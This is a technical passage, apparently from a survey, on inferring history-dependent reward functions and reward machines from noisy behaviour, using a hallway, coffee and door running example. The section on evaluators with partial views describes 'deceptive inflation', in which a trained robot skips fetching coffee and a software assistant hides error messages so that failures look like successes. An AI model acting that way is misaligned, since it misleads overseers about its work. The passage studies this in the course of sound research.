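The reverse substitution can fail, because a reward machine never affects where an action leads in the visible world. If the observer could see whether the person gets through the door, they would find that the person can enter the office only after getting coffee. That would prove that the world has memory, since the reward can't affect whether the door opens. The goal could still have memory too, because the person might also be trying to deliver the coffee.

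The difference matters once the building changes. If someone wedges the door open for good, the person who wants to enter the office goes there 73% of the time, whatever they did before, while the person who delivers coffee goes there 39% of the time after an office visit and 63% after a coffee visit. An optimal robot that wrongly assumed the first person wanted coffee delivered would enter the office only every second step instead of every step. An optimal robot that wrongly assumed the second person just wanted to enter the office would never fetch any coffee.

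### Unlocking the door

The observer can tell the two accounts apart by unlocking the door just after an office visit, while the person is watching. After that, someone who wants to enter goes to the office 63% of the time. Someone who wants to deliver coffee still has none, so they go there 39% of the time, as before.

The person has to see the observer unlock the door. Otherwise, someone who wants to enter will still think it is locked and will behave like the person who delivers coffee. The help also has to be unexpected, because a person who came to rely on it would plan differently. As a check, the observer can instead hand the person a cup of coffee, which should change the behaviour only of the person who delivers coffee. If neither intervention makes a difference, something else, such as a habit, is carrying over. These tests require the observer to have already thought of the lock,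 and choosing informative interventions systematically is a separate problem.

The observer can sometimes replace the intervention with a comparison, by asking the evaluator about something that hasn't happened. For example, the observer can ask whether entering the office without coffee, through a door that someone else has opened, is better than staying out. An evaluator who values entering prefers to enter 73% of the time, and one who values deliveries does so 50% of the time. Comparing lists of visits doesn't help if the evaluator knows how the lock works, because every list has the same return under both accounts, so the four-trajectory test gives a gap of 0.9 in either case.

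Observers may also miss some of the demonstrator's actions. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes work on noisy images and on robots whose view of the demonstrator is sometimes blocked. One early method, by Bogert and Doshi, leaves out the steps the robot couldn't see. This is risky if the goal has memory. Suppose a camera misses half the coffee visits at random, and the observer leaves out those steps. The person who delivers coffee then appears to go to the office 62% of the time after an office visit and 77% after a coffee visit, instead of 39% and 63%.

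### Hidden states in economics

Economists routinely assume that decision-makers know things the observer doesn't, such as the random shocks that affect their choices. The standard models assume that shocks at different steps are independent given the observed state. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this assumption restrictive and says economists make it to keep computation manageable. If a shock lasts, such as a sociable mood that continues all week, earlier choices help to predict later ones even though the person's reward doesn't depend on the past.

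Lasting differences between people have a similar effect. Suppose half the people in a building get a reward of 1 for each office visit and the other half get 1 for each coffee visit. Nobody's choices depend on the past, and each person goes to their preferred place 73% of the time. If the observer pools everyone's records, people go to the office 61% of the time after an office visit but only 39% of the time after a coffee visit, so they seem to remember where they last went.

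Longer sequences can reveal the mixture. After two office visits in a row, the chance of a third is 68%, because the person is now more likely to be someone who prefers the office. If people remembered only their last visit, the chance would still be 61%. Keeping each person's record separate would also reveal the mixture, if the records are long enough.

In 2009, Kasahara and Shimotsu gave general conditions for recovering the share of each type of person in such a mixture and how each type chooses. In a simple case, three periods of data are enough if the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types, and the types respond differently enough when circumstances change. In 2012, Hu and Shum showed a related result for hidden states that change over time. Five consecutive periods determine how the hidden and observed variables evolve together if different hidden states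 affect the data differently enough and some further conditions hold. Four periods are enough if the rules governing this evolution stay the same over time.

At best, results of this kind would let the observer of the hallway learn that there are two hidden states, that coffee visits lead to one and office visits to the other, and that the person goes to the office 63% of the time in one and 39% in the other. All of this is true of both the cup and the lock, because the conditions concern the probabilities of what the observer sees, and these are identical under the two accounts. The results can establish that a hidden state exists and how it behaves, but not whether it belongs to the world or to the goal.

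### Acting on beliefs

A demonstrator that can't see the whole state has to rely on what it has seen so far. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the true state and the last action. The demonstrator can summarise its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. After action a and observation z, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

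P(z | s′, a) × (sum over all states s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)),

where b(s) is the old probability of state s. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, explain that the belief captures everything in the history that matters for future decisions, so the demonstrator can treat it as its state.

Suppose the coffee machine no longer affects the lock. Instead, a caretaker locks or unlocks the door with probability 0.1 between visits, and the person finds out whether it is locked only by trying it. Entering the office still earns 1. A coffee visit tells the person nothing new about the door, so if they think it is open with probability b, that probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8b by the next decision. With one visit left, going to the office is worth b more than going to the coffee machine. At temperature 1, this gives the following chances of going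 to the office.

| Coffee visits since last trying the door | If the door was open | If the door was locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 71% | 52% |
| 1 | 69% | 54% |
| 2 | 68% | 56% |
| very many | 62% | 62% |

The reward depends only on whether the door is open now, but the person's choice depends on what they last found there and how long ago. Their belief about the door acts as a memory state. A reward machine that reproduced this behaviour exactly would need a different memory state for each number of coffee visits, so no finite machine could do it.

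The same choices could come from a changing goal. A person might know that the door is always open, but have a reward for going in that falls from 0.9 straight after a successful visit to 0.82 after one coffee visit and 0.756 after two. This person would choose exactly like someone who grows less confident that the door is open. Showing both people the open door just before they choose would distinguish them. The unsure person would then go to the office 73% of the time, and the other person's choices would stay the same.

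If the observer knows the demonstrator's beliefs, a version of the distinguishing pair still works. Whenever the demonstrator finds the door open, their belief at the next decision is 0.9, whatever happened earlier. If their choice then depends on whether they had fetched coffee before finding the door open, no Markov reward can explain it, under the same assumptions about temperature and deadlines as before.

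### Inferring the reward when the beliefs are known

Choi and Kim assume that the observer knows the whole POMDP except the reward. This includes the transition and observation probabilities, the starting belief and the discount. The data are either the demonstrator's complete policy or a record of its actions and observations, so the observer can work out the demonstrator's belief at each step.

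They write a complete policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to another node. The controller resembles a reward machine, but its nodes specify what the demonstrator does instead of what earns it a reward. Their method looks for rewards under which no small change to the policy would improve it. In an example with two nodes, two actions and two observations, there are 16 such changes. A theorem about solving POMDPs lets them check only four new nodes instead.

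The method compares policies at a finite sample of beliefs, so a reward can pass every check without making the demonstrator's policy optimal. Infinitely many rewards can pass, so Choi and Kim choose one that has few non-zero entries and separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives by a wide total margin. This choice is again a convention. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for problems about when to stop, using the agent's decisions in several environments. The observer doesn't need to see the agent's dynamics.

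Choi and Kim also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Their method can therefore explain a change in behaviour only by a change in belief, even if the demonstrator's goal has a memory.

### Inferring the reward and the beliefs together

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models an animal as acting optimally under assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and infers those assumptions along with the reward. The researcher has to know the structure of the task, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most likely. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's developers, explained in an interview (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*) that they take a family of artificial agents, each optimal for a different world, give them all the same task as the animal, and see which one matches the animal best.

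The caretaker example shows why knowing the structure helps. With one visit left, the log-odds of going to the office are the person's belief that the door is open multiplied by the reward for entering. An observer can't separate the two from a single log-odds value, because a belief of 0.9 and a reward of 1 give the same value as a belief of 0.45 and a reward of 2. Suppose, though, that the observer knows the lock changes at some fixed rate, with locking and unlocking equally likely. After very many coffee visits, the person's belief must then be 0.5. The log-odds at that point are also 0.5, so the reward is 1. Straight after the person finds the door open, the log-odds are 0.9, so the person must think the lock changes one time in ten. This method works even if the person is wrong about the caretaker.

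The calculation assumes that a belief is changing. The person whose desire to enter fades would produce the same figures, and the method would still attribute to them a belief about the caretaker. Inverse rational control can therefore separate a reward from beliefs within a model, but it can't show that leaving memory out of the goal was correct.

Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, developed the method further to study the brain. They assume that an agent acts rationally according to its own understanding of the task, and infer both that understanding and its reward. In a seminar abstract, Pitkow reports that the group trained an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and recovered the neural properties that implemented them. This is good evidence that the method can find beliefs in an agent that has them,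 but weaker evidence about animals, which may not be rational even by their own understanding.

Without a known structure, there are more unknowns than behaviour can determine. Even in the hallway with a visible cup, an observer who doesn't know what the person believes has to find four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount from the two numbers that behaviour supplies. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions make this assumption implicitly. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino and Takeuchi, 2012) uses a similar assumption to learn about the world from behaviour. If an expert acts optimally on a true model of the world, an observer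 can learn about that model by watching the expert.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is obvious. The economists' survey gives the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues (2025) could infer what the players believed about the effects of their serves. The observer of the hallway can't assume the reward in this way, because they are trying to find out whether it is for entering or for delivering.

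### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The problem remains if we ask an evaluator who can't see everything either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that evaluators form a belief about what happened from what they saw, then compare the returns they expect under that belief. Each return in the logistic formula therefore becomes an average over the trajectories the evaluator thinks possible.

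Suppose a robot fetches coffee from a machine that fails one time in ten. The evaluator wants coffee delivered, and can see where the robot goes but not whether it has a cup. The trajectory "coffee, office" has a return of 0.9 with a cup and 0 without one, so the evaluator values it at 0.81. An observer who forgets that the evaluator can't see the cup would learn a return of 0.81 with or without a cup.

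These errors cancel on average as long as the robot uses the coffee machine properly. But a robot trained on the learned return has no reason to press the button. It could walk to the machine and then to the office without coffee, and the evaluator would be just as satisfied. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Their example is a software assistant that hides error messages, so that a failed installation looks as if it might have succeeded. They prove that when observations are deterministic, a suboptimal policy learned in this way must inflate its apparent performance, give up some true return to make a good impression, or both.

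An observer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can infer more from the comparisons. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then determine the return of every trajectory up to a constant and a set of changes called the ambiguity. Sometimes there is no ambiguity, but it can also be large enough to make the learned policy arbitrarily bad.

In the hallway, the size of the ambiguity depends on how much memory the reward may have. If the reward depends only on the visit and whether the robot has a cup, the observer can recover it by comparing trajectories of different lengths. An office visit at the start reveals the value of arriving without a cup, which the observer can use to work out the value of a delivery from "coffee, office".

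If the reward may depend on the history, arriving without a cup might be worth more after a failed attempt than after no attempt. A reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 after a failed attempt has the same average as a reward of 0.9 in both cases, so the evaluator's judgement of "coffee, office" fits both equally well. But an optimal robot with the second reward would go straight to the office when the coffee machine failed, instead of trying again. Judgements of "coffee, coffee, office" could rule out the second reward, because two attempts produce a cup 99% of the time, but a reward with a longer memory could match those judgements too.

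An evaluator's limited view can also make a Markov reward look history-dependent. Suppose the observer can see the cup and chooses two recordings, "coffee, coffee" and "office, coffee", that both end with the robot carrying one. The observer sees the same final state in both, but the evaluator is 99% sure that there is a cup after the first and only 90% sure after the second. Adding an office visit is therefore worth 0.80 after the first and 0.73 after the second. The four-trajectory test would find a gap of 0.07, although the evaluator cares only about whether a cup arrives. To avoid this false positive, the observer has to show the evaluator the cup or choose beginnings that leave the evaluator with the same belief.

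Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator has no changing internal state. They contrast this with Kausik and colleagues (2024), who model an evaluator whose choices depend on a hidden state with its own dynamics, similar to an emotional state. Showing such an evaluator the cup would not be enough to rule out a false alarm, because two recordings that end in the same place could leave the evaluator in different moods.

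## How much data does it take when choices are noisy?

An observer with a finite record has to estimate the history policy from how often each choice followed each history, then decide which differences in these frequencies are real rather than due to chance. Suppose the world has no hidden facts and the demonstrator is soft-optimal, so chance is the only source of error.

### Testing one pair of histories

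The observer can make two kinds of error. They can invent memory by mistaking a chance difference for a real one, or they can miss memory that is there. A common convention accepts a 5% risk of inventing memory and a 20% risk of missing it. If the true probabilities of some action after two histories are p₁ and p₂, the observer then needs to see about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

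choices after each history, where 7.85 comes from the two error rates.

For the hallway, where the two chances of going to the office are 63.2% and 38.7%, the formula gives 62 choices after each kind of visit, or about 125 visits in all.

The observer needs far more data when choices are noisier, and the amount grows roughly with the square of the temperature. At temperature 5, the gap in log-odds shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and the two probabilities become 52.7% and 47.7%. The observer then needs about 1,570 choices after each kind of visit.

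If the observer stopped at 62 choices of each kind, they would detect the memory only about 9% of the time, so finding no significant difference would be almost no evidence that the reward is Markov.

### Why longer memories need more data

An observer who doesn't know what the demonstrator remembers has to compare choices across many histories. If they compare choices after every possible sequence of recent visits, each extra visit doubles the number of sequences, so fewer choices follow each one. The number of pairs to test grows even faster. Sequences of five visits give 496 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms if the demonstrator had no memory.

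The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the tests. The table shows how much data it would then take to detect a gap as large as the hallway's in any given pair, if all sequences were equally common.

| Visits in each sequence | Sequences | Pairs to test | Choices needed after each sequence | Total visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 62 | 124 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 124 | 990 |
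| 5 | 32 | 496 | 176 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 299 | 306,000 |

Most of the increase comes from dividing the record among more sequences. Going from one visit to five multiplies the number of sequences by 16, while the correction for extra tests multiplies the number of choices needed after each sequence by less than three. Some sequences are also rarer than others. The person makes five coffee visits in a row about once in 111 visits, so seeing that sequence 176 times would take about 19,500 visits.

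Comparing recent visits also assumes that the person forgets everything that happened before them. If only the first delivery of the morning counts, the observer needs whole histories from the start of the day, which are even rarer. If a 13-step history occurs once in 1.6 million attempts, the observer would need about 100 million attempts to see it 62 times.

A reward machine makes the problem easier, because the observer can pool all the histories that lead to the same memory state. A two-state machine for the hallway has only two choice probabilities to estimate, however long the record is. But pooling doesn't help much with a rule that rarely applies. Suppose the person spills their coffee once in 1,000 visits. Even if the observer already knew both choice probabilities, they would need about 31 spills, or about 31,000 visits, to tell whether a spill resets the memory.

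### From frequencies to a machine

Shehab and colleagues extended their 2025 method to finite sets of demonstrations by adding a statistical test. They estimate each probability by the corresponding frequency, and use a bound on how far the frequencies are likely to be from the truth. If the demonstrator has k actions and the record contains n choices in a given state after a given history, the chance that the errors in the estimated probabilities add up to more than ε is at most

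(2ᵏ − 2) × exp(−nε²/2).

The test compares two histories by adding up the differences between their frequencies and setting ε to half the total. If the true probabilities were the same for both histories, at least one estimate would have to be off by ε or more. The test accepts the histories as a distinguishing pair if their bounds add up to no more than a chosen threshold.

This test is cautious, so it is less likely than an ordinary test to find memory where there is none, but more likely to miss real memory. If the observed frequencies in the hallway exactly matched the true probabilities, it would need about 146 choices after each kind of visit at a 5% threshold, compared with about 30 for an ordinary test.

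The bound applies to one pair of histories in one state. It doesn't limit the chance of a false pair among thousands of tests, or the chance that the final machine is wrong. One false pair can leave the original solver without a solution, so Shehab and colleagues replaced it with a weighted MAX-SAT solver. The new solver still requires every label to lead to exactly one next memory state, but it satisfies as many of the distinguishing pairs as possible instead of requiring all of them.

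Using a MAX-SAT solver makes it harder to decide how many memory states there are. The exact method adds a memory state whenever its solver finds no solution. The MAX-SAT solver always returns an answer, and allowing more memory states never reduces the number of pairs it can satisfy, so the observer needs another criterion for when to stop adding states.

### A robot arm and some mice

Shehab and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. From a million trajectories, each 160 steps long, they obtained 1,472 distinguishing pairs at a threshold of 0.001. About 28 of these pairs were false, and with all the pairs included, the original solver found no machine. The MAX-SAT solver found two, not counting renamings. They still got two after using the true machine to remove the false pairs, so the false pairs did not cause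 the remaining ambiguity.

A million trajectories give each state only about nine visits on average, because the arm has 17.4 million states in this experiment. With 25 actions to choose from, the test needs about 50 choices after each of the two histories it compares, even if the arm never takes the same action after both. Most states therefore have too few visits to contribute anything.

Chance probably doesn't explain all the false pairs. When Shehab and colleagues made the threshold 100 times stricter, their number fell only from about 28 to 12, although nearly all of them should have disappeared if they were due to sampling noise. Some of the rest may come from dividing the arm's continuous positions and speeds into discrete states, because the arm could be in slightly different positions after different histories and still appear to be in the same state.

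They also analysed real mice in the 127-node labyrinth, using 200 trajectories of 22 steps from the thirsty group. They used three labels, for the water port, the home node and everywhere else, and allowed at most two memory states. The solver returned a single machine, which fits a mouse that first heads for the water and, after drinking, explores or goes home.

The evidence for this machine is thin. The record contains 4,400 choices, or about 35 per node, before the observer divides them by history. The mice had four actions, so at the threshold of 0.001 the test needs at least 21 choices after each of two histories in the same node, and about 82 if the two sets of frequencies half overlap. Only the busiest nodes could have had enough choices to tell two histories apart. With only two memory states, the analysis also couldn't have found a timer for the 90 seconds between drinks. Shehab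 and colleagues point out that the machine agrees with earlier descriptions of the mice, which is encouraging, but predicting new trajectories would be more convincing.

### Scoring whole machines

Topper and colleagues score complete machines instead of testing pairs of histories. For each candidate machine, they use the labels to find the memory state before every action, then calculate how likely a demonstrator with that machine would be to take all the recorded actions. They multiply this likelihood by a prior, which is how plausible the machine was before they saw the data. Their prior favours simple machines by giving each transition a three-in-four chance of earning no reward and a three-in-five chance of leaving the memory state unchanged.

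The candidates are all the machines with a known number of memory states and a known set of possible reward amounts. The hallway has 256 candidates when the amounts are 0 and 1. Knowing the amounts is a strong assumption. The delivery and pickup rewards produce the same behaviour, but an observer who knows that every amount is 0 or 1 can rule out the pickup reward, which uses 0.9 and −0.1. Shaping the memory states can then no longer turn the delivery reward into any other candidate.

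There are usually too many machines to score them all, so Topper and colleagues use simulated annealing. They start with a random machine and repeatedly change some of its entries. They always accept a change that improves the score, and sometimes accept one that doesn't, but less often as the search goes on. Changing one entry at a time wasn't enough to escape poor solutions, so they change many at once early in the search.

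They tested the method on three grid worlds. For each, they ran the search three times, kept the machine with the best score and trained an agent on its reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator's average reward | Agent's average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recharge, after drying off if wet | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
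| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could do better than the demonstrator because it didn't make random mistakes. Its performance is good evidence that the inferred rewards are useful in the environments they came from, but weaker evidence that the method found the right machines, because any policy-equivalent machine would let an agent do just as well.

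Topper and colleagues' Bayesian method can't estimate the probability that a goal has memory, although a Bayesian method could in principle. It fixes the number of memory states in advance, and its search returns only the best machine it finds. Its scores aren't true probabilities either, because the logarithm of the likelihood is divided by a number between 50 and 300 to keep the data from overwhelming the prior. In the recharging task this number is 200, so 200 decisions carry as much weight as one normally would. Topper and colleagues suggest letting the search also change the number of memory states. The later method of Shehab and colleagues does search for this number, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the machines it finds.

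### Comparing fits with and without memory

An observer can compare a Markov model with a history-dependent one by checking which makes the record more probable. In the hallway at temperature 1, after 100 visits, the record is typically about 20 times as probable under the true two-state machine as under the best memoryless model. After 300 visits, it is typically about 9,000 times as probable.

However, a model with memory is more flexible, so the observer has to either penalise it or test both models on new data. The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of choices from a model's log-likelihood for each quantity the model has to estimate. The two-state machine has one more choice probability to estimate than the memoryless model. On average, its advantage in log-likelihood exceeds the extra penalty after about 70 visits at temperature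 1 and about 3,200 at temperature 5.

Testing on new data can also hide memory that exists. Suppose the observer uses 200 visits to estimate a separate probability for each of the 32 sequences of five visits. These estimates would be so inaccurate that the model would predict new visits worse than a memoryless model. It would lose about 0.06 of log-likelihood per visit compared with the true probabilities, while the memoryless model would lose about 0.03. A model that used only the last visit would predict better than both. An observer who tried only the five-visit model might wrongly conclude that the person has no memory.

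This problem arises with real animals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses mice that chose between two options while the better option changed from time to time. It describes the mouse's state by its recent choices and whether each was correct. Each trial has four possible combinations, so a history of five trials already gives 1,024 states. The paper notes that as histories get longer, a fixed set of demonstrations samples these states too thinly.

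### Switching rewards in animals

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWIRL, a model for long recordings of freely moving animals. SWIRL divides each recording into stretches governed by hidden modes, such as seeking water or going home, and each mode has its own reward.

SWIRL uses history in two ways. The probability of switching to another mode depends on the current mode and the animal's location, so a mouse can lose interest in water once it has reached the port. Within a mode, the reward and policy can also depend on the last few states. Ke and colleagues implement this by treating each sequence of recent states as a single state.

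Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to simulated data and two sets of animal recordings, and report that it outperformed models without history dependence. Two of the comparison models are special cases of SWIRL, so only better predictions of recordings not used to fit the models would be evidence that history matters.

Even then, the better predictions wouldn't establish what the animal wants. SWIRL derives the policy in each mode from that mode's reward, so the modelled animal doesn't plan for the mode it will enter next. A demonstrator with a reward machine, by contrast, fetches coffee because having it will lead to reward later.

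In the hallway, a model with two such modes could still produce exactly the same choice probabilities as the delivery reward. It would make coffee worth 0.46 more than the office when the person is empty-handed, and the office worth 0.54 more than coffee when they are carrying a cup. No amount of new data from the same hallway could distinguish the two models. But if the office closed for good, a person with the delivery reward would lose interest in coffee, while a person with the two-mode rewards would still fetch it.

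### If the observer could see the rewards

An observer needs much less data when it sees noisy rewards as well as choices. Corazza and colleagues assume that the noise in each reward stays within a known limit. If two rewards differ by more than twice this limit, they can't come from the same transition of the machine.

Suppose each reward in the hallway varies by up to 0.2 in either direction. An office visit earns at least 0.8 if the person is carrying coffee and at most 0.2 if they aren't. The difference is always more than 0.4, the most that this variation alone could produce, so one office visit of each kind proves that the reward depends on the past. Inferring this from choices took about 125 visits.

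If the noise has no known limit, the observer has to compare averages. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the reward for a delivery, about 16 office visits of each kind are enough for the same error rates as before. This number doesn't depend on the demonstrator's temperature, whereas an observer relying on choices would need 1,570 of each kind at temperature 5. The averages would also distinguish the delivery reward from the pickup reward, which no number of choices can do.

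In *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Dohmen, Topper and colleagues also infer machines from reward signals, but their machines behave probabilistically. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* uses noisy labels, but its method's input includes which runs ended in success and which in a dead end. That information would be enough to separate lasting success from lasting failure in the block-stacking task, where the robot made the same choices after both.

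These methods suit an engineer who can record the reward signal an agent receives. Someone observing a mouse can record when it drinks, but not how much it values a drink, and so has to rely on its choices.

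## Can memory in the goal be told from habit or error?

Someone who doesn't care about coffee could produce the hallway record out of habit. A person who gets no reward for anything they do there, but has log-odds of 0.5 in favour of switching places, switches 62.2% of the time. The person who wants coffee delivered switches 61.3% of the time after an office visit and 63.2% after a coffee visit. At the usual error rates, it would take about 20,000 visits to show that these last two figures differ.

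Even 20,000 visits would distinguish the habit from the goal only if the habit were equally strong in both places. If the log-odds of switching are 0.459 after an office visit and 0.541 after a coffee visit, the habit produces exactly the same probabilities as the wish to have coffee delivered, and no amount of data from the same hallway could tell the two people apart. A robot that mistook the goal for a habit would have no reason to deliver coffee, and one that mistook a habit for the goal would deliver it to someone who didn't care.

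### Every reward fits some way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's habits, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help. The observer then looks for planner-reward pairs that produce this behaviour.

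Any possible reward can fit a person's behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person does. The table shows five pairs of planner and reward that fit someone who always alternates between the coffee machine and the office.

| How the person plans | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Makes the best possible plan | 1 for each delivery |
| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
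| Takes the visit with the higher immediate reward | 1 for each switch |
| Takes the visit with the lower immediate reward | −1 for each switch |
| Makes the worst possible plan | −1 for each delivery |

This ambiguity is much worse than potential shaping, because the rewards lead to opposite behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Everitt and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that whatever a robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. Let R be the reward with the widest range between the best and worst achievable returns. The robot's regret under R is its distance from the top of this range, and its regret under −R is its distance from the bottom. The two regrets add up to the whole range, so at least one is half of it or more. Both R and −R fit the person's behaviour, so the observer can't rule either out.

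Watching the person in other environments doesn't necessarily help. If the person stops fetching coffee when the office closes, the coffee may have been for the office, or the person may be following a fixed routine that includes a rule for when the office is closed.

### Why simplicity doesn't help much

Most of these explanations seem contrived, but choosing the simplest one does not reliably rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a pair fitting the person's behaviour can also produce the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into a fixed routine with zero reward, so the program for this contrived pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. Reversing the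 sign of the reward and making the planner do the opposite also takes only a few instructions, so the best plan for deliveries and the worst plan for avoiding them are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They call this claim a conjecture, and it is much less certain than the proofs. An accurate account of someone's goals and biases could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that account and add to it.

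But even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair would be shorter by only a few instructions, and a different programming language could reverse the order. Such a small difference is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants coffee delivered or wants to avoid it.

### Adding assumptions about how people plan

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as reasonable planning or a plausible reward, and that these can't come from observation alone. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what someone else wants.

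An observer could look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls, which fits two opposite goals. She might want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show whether it had used the cards or Bob's behaviour. However, the observer would need to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represented that probability, and it is much harder to establish what part of a human brain represents.

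Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network to try to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who consistently made the worst plan for the opposite reward would also satisfy it. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

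They tested these ideas in grid worlds on twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones. The table shows what share of the maximum reward an agent would earn if it planned optimally for the inferred reward.

| What the observer assumes | Average share of the maximum |
| --- | --- |
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is noisy in the standard way | 80% |
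| Nothing about the planner, but some rewards are known | 90% |
| The planner is close to optimal | 85–86% |
| Neither known rewards nor a near-optimal planner | −4% to 3% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. With an optimal demonstrator and new walls in the grid, one of the two versions in that row predicted 72% of the demonstrator's actions, while no other method predicted more than 64%. Yet the reward it inferred was almost worthless. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that an observer has found the right reward.

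Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners. An exact planner recovered 98% of the maximum reward from an optimal demonstrator, while the learned planners recovered about 87%. But the exact planner recovered only 9% from a demonstrator with standard noise, so its advantage depends on knowing what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes.

For the hallway example, a task with a known reward might be a choice between two identical water fountains. If the person alternated between them 62% of the time for no apparent reason, it would be reasonable to suspect a habit in the hallway too. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

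### When the planner has a memory too

A distinguishing pair shows that the reward depends on history if the planner ignores the past and the earlier assumptions about noise and deadlines hold. If the planner can have habits, the pair shows only that the reward or the planner depends on history. Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers this case, because the state in their model can include the whole history.

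Goals and habits can also combine. Suppose the person chooses soft-optimally for some delivery reward, except that a habit they don't plan for adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of switching. Every row of this table produces the same hallway record.

| Reward for a delivery | Habit added after a coffee visit | Habit added after an office visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
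| 0 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 1.11 | 0.89 |

The three numbers in each row add up to 1, the amount by which a coffee visit raises the log-odds of going to the office next, compared with an office visit. The observer can measure this total but not how much of it comes from the goal. The person in the last row makes deliveries despite disliking them.

A habit can also hide a goal. If someone gets a reward of 1 for each delivery but has a habit, of strength 0.5, of repeating their last visit, they go to the office 51% of the time whatever they did before. An observer would find no distinguishing pair and might conclude that the person hardly cares where they go.

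Counting memory states doesn't show whether the memory belongs to a habit or to the reward. Suppose a person's habit depends on which of two places they visited last, and their reward depends on whether they have made the first delivery of the morning. An observer might find up to four memory states, but the person's choices wouldn't show which distinction belonged to the habit and which to the reward.

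### Habits and lasting differences in economics

Economists face a related problem when they study records of many people. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment itself raised their risk or because they were always more likely to lose their jobs. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), James Heckman called a real effect of the past "true state dependence" and distinguished it from the spurious effect that lasting differences between people can produce.

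Panel data, which follow the same people over several periods, can often separate the effect of the past from lasting differences between people. Suppose the people in a building differ in how much they like the office, but each person's liking stays the same. The sequences "office, coffee, office, coffee" and "office, office, coffee, coffee" contain the same visits in a different order, so if the past has no effect, each person is equally likely to produce either. The two sequences will then be equally common in the building, whatever mixture of people it contains.

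If everyone behaves like the person who delivers coffee, the alternating sequence is about 2.7 times as common as the other. The ratio stays the same even if each person also leans towards one place by a fixed amount in log-odds, because the leaning cancels out of the ratio. Gary Chamberlain used this kind of cancellation in 1985 to estimate state dependence without estimating each person's leaning.

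The method works less well if people's leanings change. A mood that lasted for two or three visits would make runs of the same visit more common, which could hide the alternation. The more important limit is that true state dependence, as Heckman defines it, includes any change that past experience makes to a person's preferences or to the prices and constraints they face. A person carrying a cup, a person who has unlocked a door and a person with a habit of alternating all show true state dependence, and all three can produce the same ratio of 2.7.

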